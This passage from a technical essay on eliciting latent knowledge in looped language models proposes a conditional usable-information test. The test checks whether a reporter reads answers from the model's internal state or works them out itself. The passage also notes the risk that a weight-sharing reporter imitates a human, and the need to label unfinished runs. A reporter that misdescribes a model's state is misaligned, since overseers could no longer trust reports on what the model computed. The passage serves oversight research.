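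A better safeguard is to measure what the model's state adds to what the reporter could do without it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which counts only what one source adds beyond another. With e for the output of a looped model's opening layers, s for its state after some iteration and Y for the answer, it is

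I_V(s → Y | e) = H_V(Y | e) − H_V(Y | e, s)

If the reporter gets the answer as often from e alone as with the state s, the state has added nothing and the reporter computed the answer itself. If it can only guess from e alone but succeeds with s, the loop computed the answer, except for the few steps the reporter can do by itself. The source compares representations in general, and using its formula to audit a reporter goes beyond that.

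A reporter that borrows the model's own block for a few extra iterations could use the facts already stored there, and with six extra iterations it would give the early-stopping model's right answer. But it would then be describing what the model could work out, not what it had worked out. Christiano and colleagues also warn that a reporter that shares weights with the predictor may be more likely to imitate a human.

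The accurate report on the early-stopping model is that it hasn't reached an answer, which corresponds to the "?" that Halpern and colleagues allow their algorithms to return. A reporter trained only to choose among answers can't give that reply. Its training would have to include states from unfinished runs, labelled as unfinished, and states from every iteration at which the halting rule might stop. Otherwise, a reporter fitted to states from iteration 32 may misread the same model's states from iteration 2.
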